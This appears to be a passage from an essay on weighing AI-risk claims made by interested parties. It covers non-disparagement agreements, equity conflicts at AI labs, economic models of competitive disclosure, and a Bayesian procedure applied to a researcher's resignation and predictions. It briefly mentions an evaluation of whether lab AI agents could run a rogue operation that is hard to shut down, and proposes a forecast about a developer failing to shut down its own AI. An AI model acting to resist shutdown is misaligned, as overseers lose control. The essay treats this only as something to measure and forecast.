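A former employee who has signed a non-disparagement agreement can praise the company but can't criticise it, so an observer can infer very little from the absence of complaints. Former OpenAI staff used a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, to declare whether they had signed one. One who had signed reported selling all of their OpenAI shares to limit any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Selling shares removes the financial interest just as well as giving them up, but it is weaker evidence of sincerity because the seller gets the money.

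Coxon's sacrifice was more limited than some headlines suggested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. An industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce their value, while a scandal that hurt only Anthropic might increase it. His resignation thread attacked both companies, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to make money from his OpenAI shares.

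He also gained fame, although he said the size of the response surprised him. He told Hindustan Times that he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and AI safety advocates for advice. They helped spread his thread, which partly explains its reach but doesn't change what he gave up.

Coxon made two claims that need different evidence. One was that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. We can be fairly confident that this is true of at least some of them, because Coxon had spent three years among them and had little to gain by lying, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly confirmed that he held such a belief.

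His resignation gives much less support to his other claim, that the danger is real. Members of doomsday sects were also sincere when they sold their homes before a predicted date that then passed without incident. His admission that Anthropic wasn't yet cutting corners is among his more credible statements, because it weakened his own case.

One resignation is also weaker evidence than it seems when thousands of people could have resigned. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, and each has a 1% chance of leaving with a public warning this year if the danger is small, or a 2% chance if it is large. At least one resignation is almost certain either way, so hearing of one shouldn't change anyone's mind. Twenty resignations would be about 50 times as likely if the danger were large. These figures assume that the researchers decide independently, but a famous resignation may prompt others.

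In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk. He still planned to accept shares in Anthropic if he stayed long enough to earn them, and to keep reconsidering the decision. He wanted the money partly for donations and partly for his family, his security and his own projects.

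A reader objected that paying safety evaluators in shares creates a conflict of interest. Carlsmith agreed, but noted that employees on a cash salary may also avoid annoying people at work. An Anthropic colleague who holds shares said he had never noticed them affecting his advice. He thought his friendships and his secure, high-status job biased him far more. Another reader replied that the colleague might not notice such an influence, which the experiments on auditors and advisers support.

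Carlsmith's shares make his warnings more credible and his reassurances less so. If he told colleagues that Anthropic should stop training a model, they would know he stood to lose money along with them. But if he told the public a model was safe, people would have to consider what he stood to gain. Outsiders would have found both kinds of statement easier to interpret if he had turned the shares down. Accepting them doesn't show that he was insincere about the danger, since he openly gave reasons for wanting the money that were unrelated to the danger.

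### When rivals bring out the truth

An observer might hope that builders and advocates will expose each other's errors, as opposing lawyers do in court. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this works. They assumed that claims could be verified, so a party could withhold information but couldn't lie about it.

A sufficiently shrewd observer may not need a rival party. Suppose a lab scores each model from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very dangerous), and can publish the score or hide it but can't fake it. If a regulator assumes that any hidden score is a 5, a lab with a lower score does better by publishing it. Only labs with a 5 have nothing to gain from publishing, so the regulator can correctly treat a hidden score as a 5.

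This reasoning fails if the regulator doesn't know that the score exists, or draws no conclusion when it isn't disclosed. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated or poorly informed observer. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the observer is trying to make a decision that benefits the parties. In other settings the observer needs both competition and scepticism.

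Opposed interests help because someone gains from correcting each mistake. If the public thought a model scored 2 when it actually scored 4, advocates would want to publish the true score. If the public thought it scored 5, the lab would. Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want people to know it.

The dispute over AI often fails to meet these conditions. Labs hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models, and advocates can't publish scores they haven't seen. Putting evaluators inside the labs helps, but only if the evaluators can publish what they find. Companies could leave METR's spring pilot without saying so publicly, so readers couldn't have treated a company's absence as a bad sign.

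Claims about extinction cannot be verified in advance. When parties lose little by misreporting, an observer who hears two conflicting accounts may still choose wrongly.

There may also be truths that neither side wants known. Suppose a new model is much less capable than people think. The lab wants it to look powerful, and an advocate for new rules has little reason to correct that impression. A competing lab, a sceptical academic or an investor betting against the shares would have more reason to do so. Hostile outsiders can be useful for the same reason. Bass got important parts of his case against METR wrong, but his accusation led Moskovitz to say publicly that his Anthropic shares were in a foundation.

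Economists have also tested how people respond to incomplete disclosure. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2021) notes that earlier research had found people don't treat missing information as sufficiently bad news. In her experiment, competition left the people receiving information better off because it led senders to disclose more, but it didn't significantly change what those people inferred when a sender disclosed nothing.

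Penczynski, Koch and Zhang, in *Disclosure of Verifiable Information under Competition*, likewise found that sellers disclosed more when they had competitors. Sellers often reported selectively, and buyers lowered their bids in response, but not by enough. An observer of the AI dispute should probably be more suspicious of missing information than feels natural, especially when a lab could easily have published it.

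### A short procedure

An observer who can't investigate a claim herself can work through these steps:

1. Write down exactly what the speaker claimed, and separate the facts from the value judgements.
2. Check whatever doesn't depend on trusting the speaker.
3. For the rest, guess how likely this speaker would be to say it if it were true, and if it were false.
4. Look for people who reached the same conclusion by a different route.
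5. Decide what future event would change your mind, and when to look for it.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang provides an example from the builders' side. After Coxon resigned, Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times. Whether a prediction is irresponsible is partly a value judgement, since even a true warning can cause a harmful panic. The factual part is presumably that catastrophe is too unlikely to justify such talk.

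That part can't be checked directly, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if the world took the predictions seriously. Suppose Huang would make this remark 95% of the time if the danger were small and 90% of the time if it were large. Someone who had put the chance of a large danger at 20% should lower it to 19% after hearing it. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk support his view much better, because superforecasters don't sell chips. If Huang ever said that the danger justified selling fewer chips, people should give that statement far more weight.

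International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". He meant the end of 2027, but "could" and "out of control" are so vague that he could claim to have been right whatever happens. A more useful claim would be that, by 31 December 2027, some developer will have been unable to shut down one of its own AI systems for at least a week.

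An observer can already compare some of what Coxon said with other evidence. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, which fits METR's judgement in the spring that AI agents inside the labs couldn't yet make a rogue operation hard to shut down. He had no Anthropic shares to protect, but someone who has just resigned in alarm is unlikely to call the danger remote. Suppose he would make his 2027 prediction 60% of the time if it were going to come true and 40% if it weren't. An observer who had given the more precise version a 5% chance should raise that to about 7%.

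For support, Coxon said he had heard the phrase "crunch time" from colleagues at Anthropic. They work for the same company and talk to one another, so their agreement adds little. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is more independent, but it concerns how fast AI is improving, not whether people will lose control of it.

The observer can check the prediction in January 2028. If nothing of the kind has happened by then, that should count heavily against Coxon if he meant a 90% chance, but hardly at all if he meant 10%. Axios points out that a 10% estimate inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, so it would help if Coxon said now which he meant.
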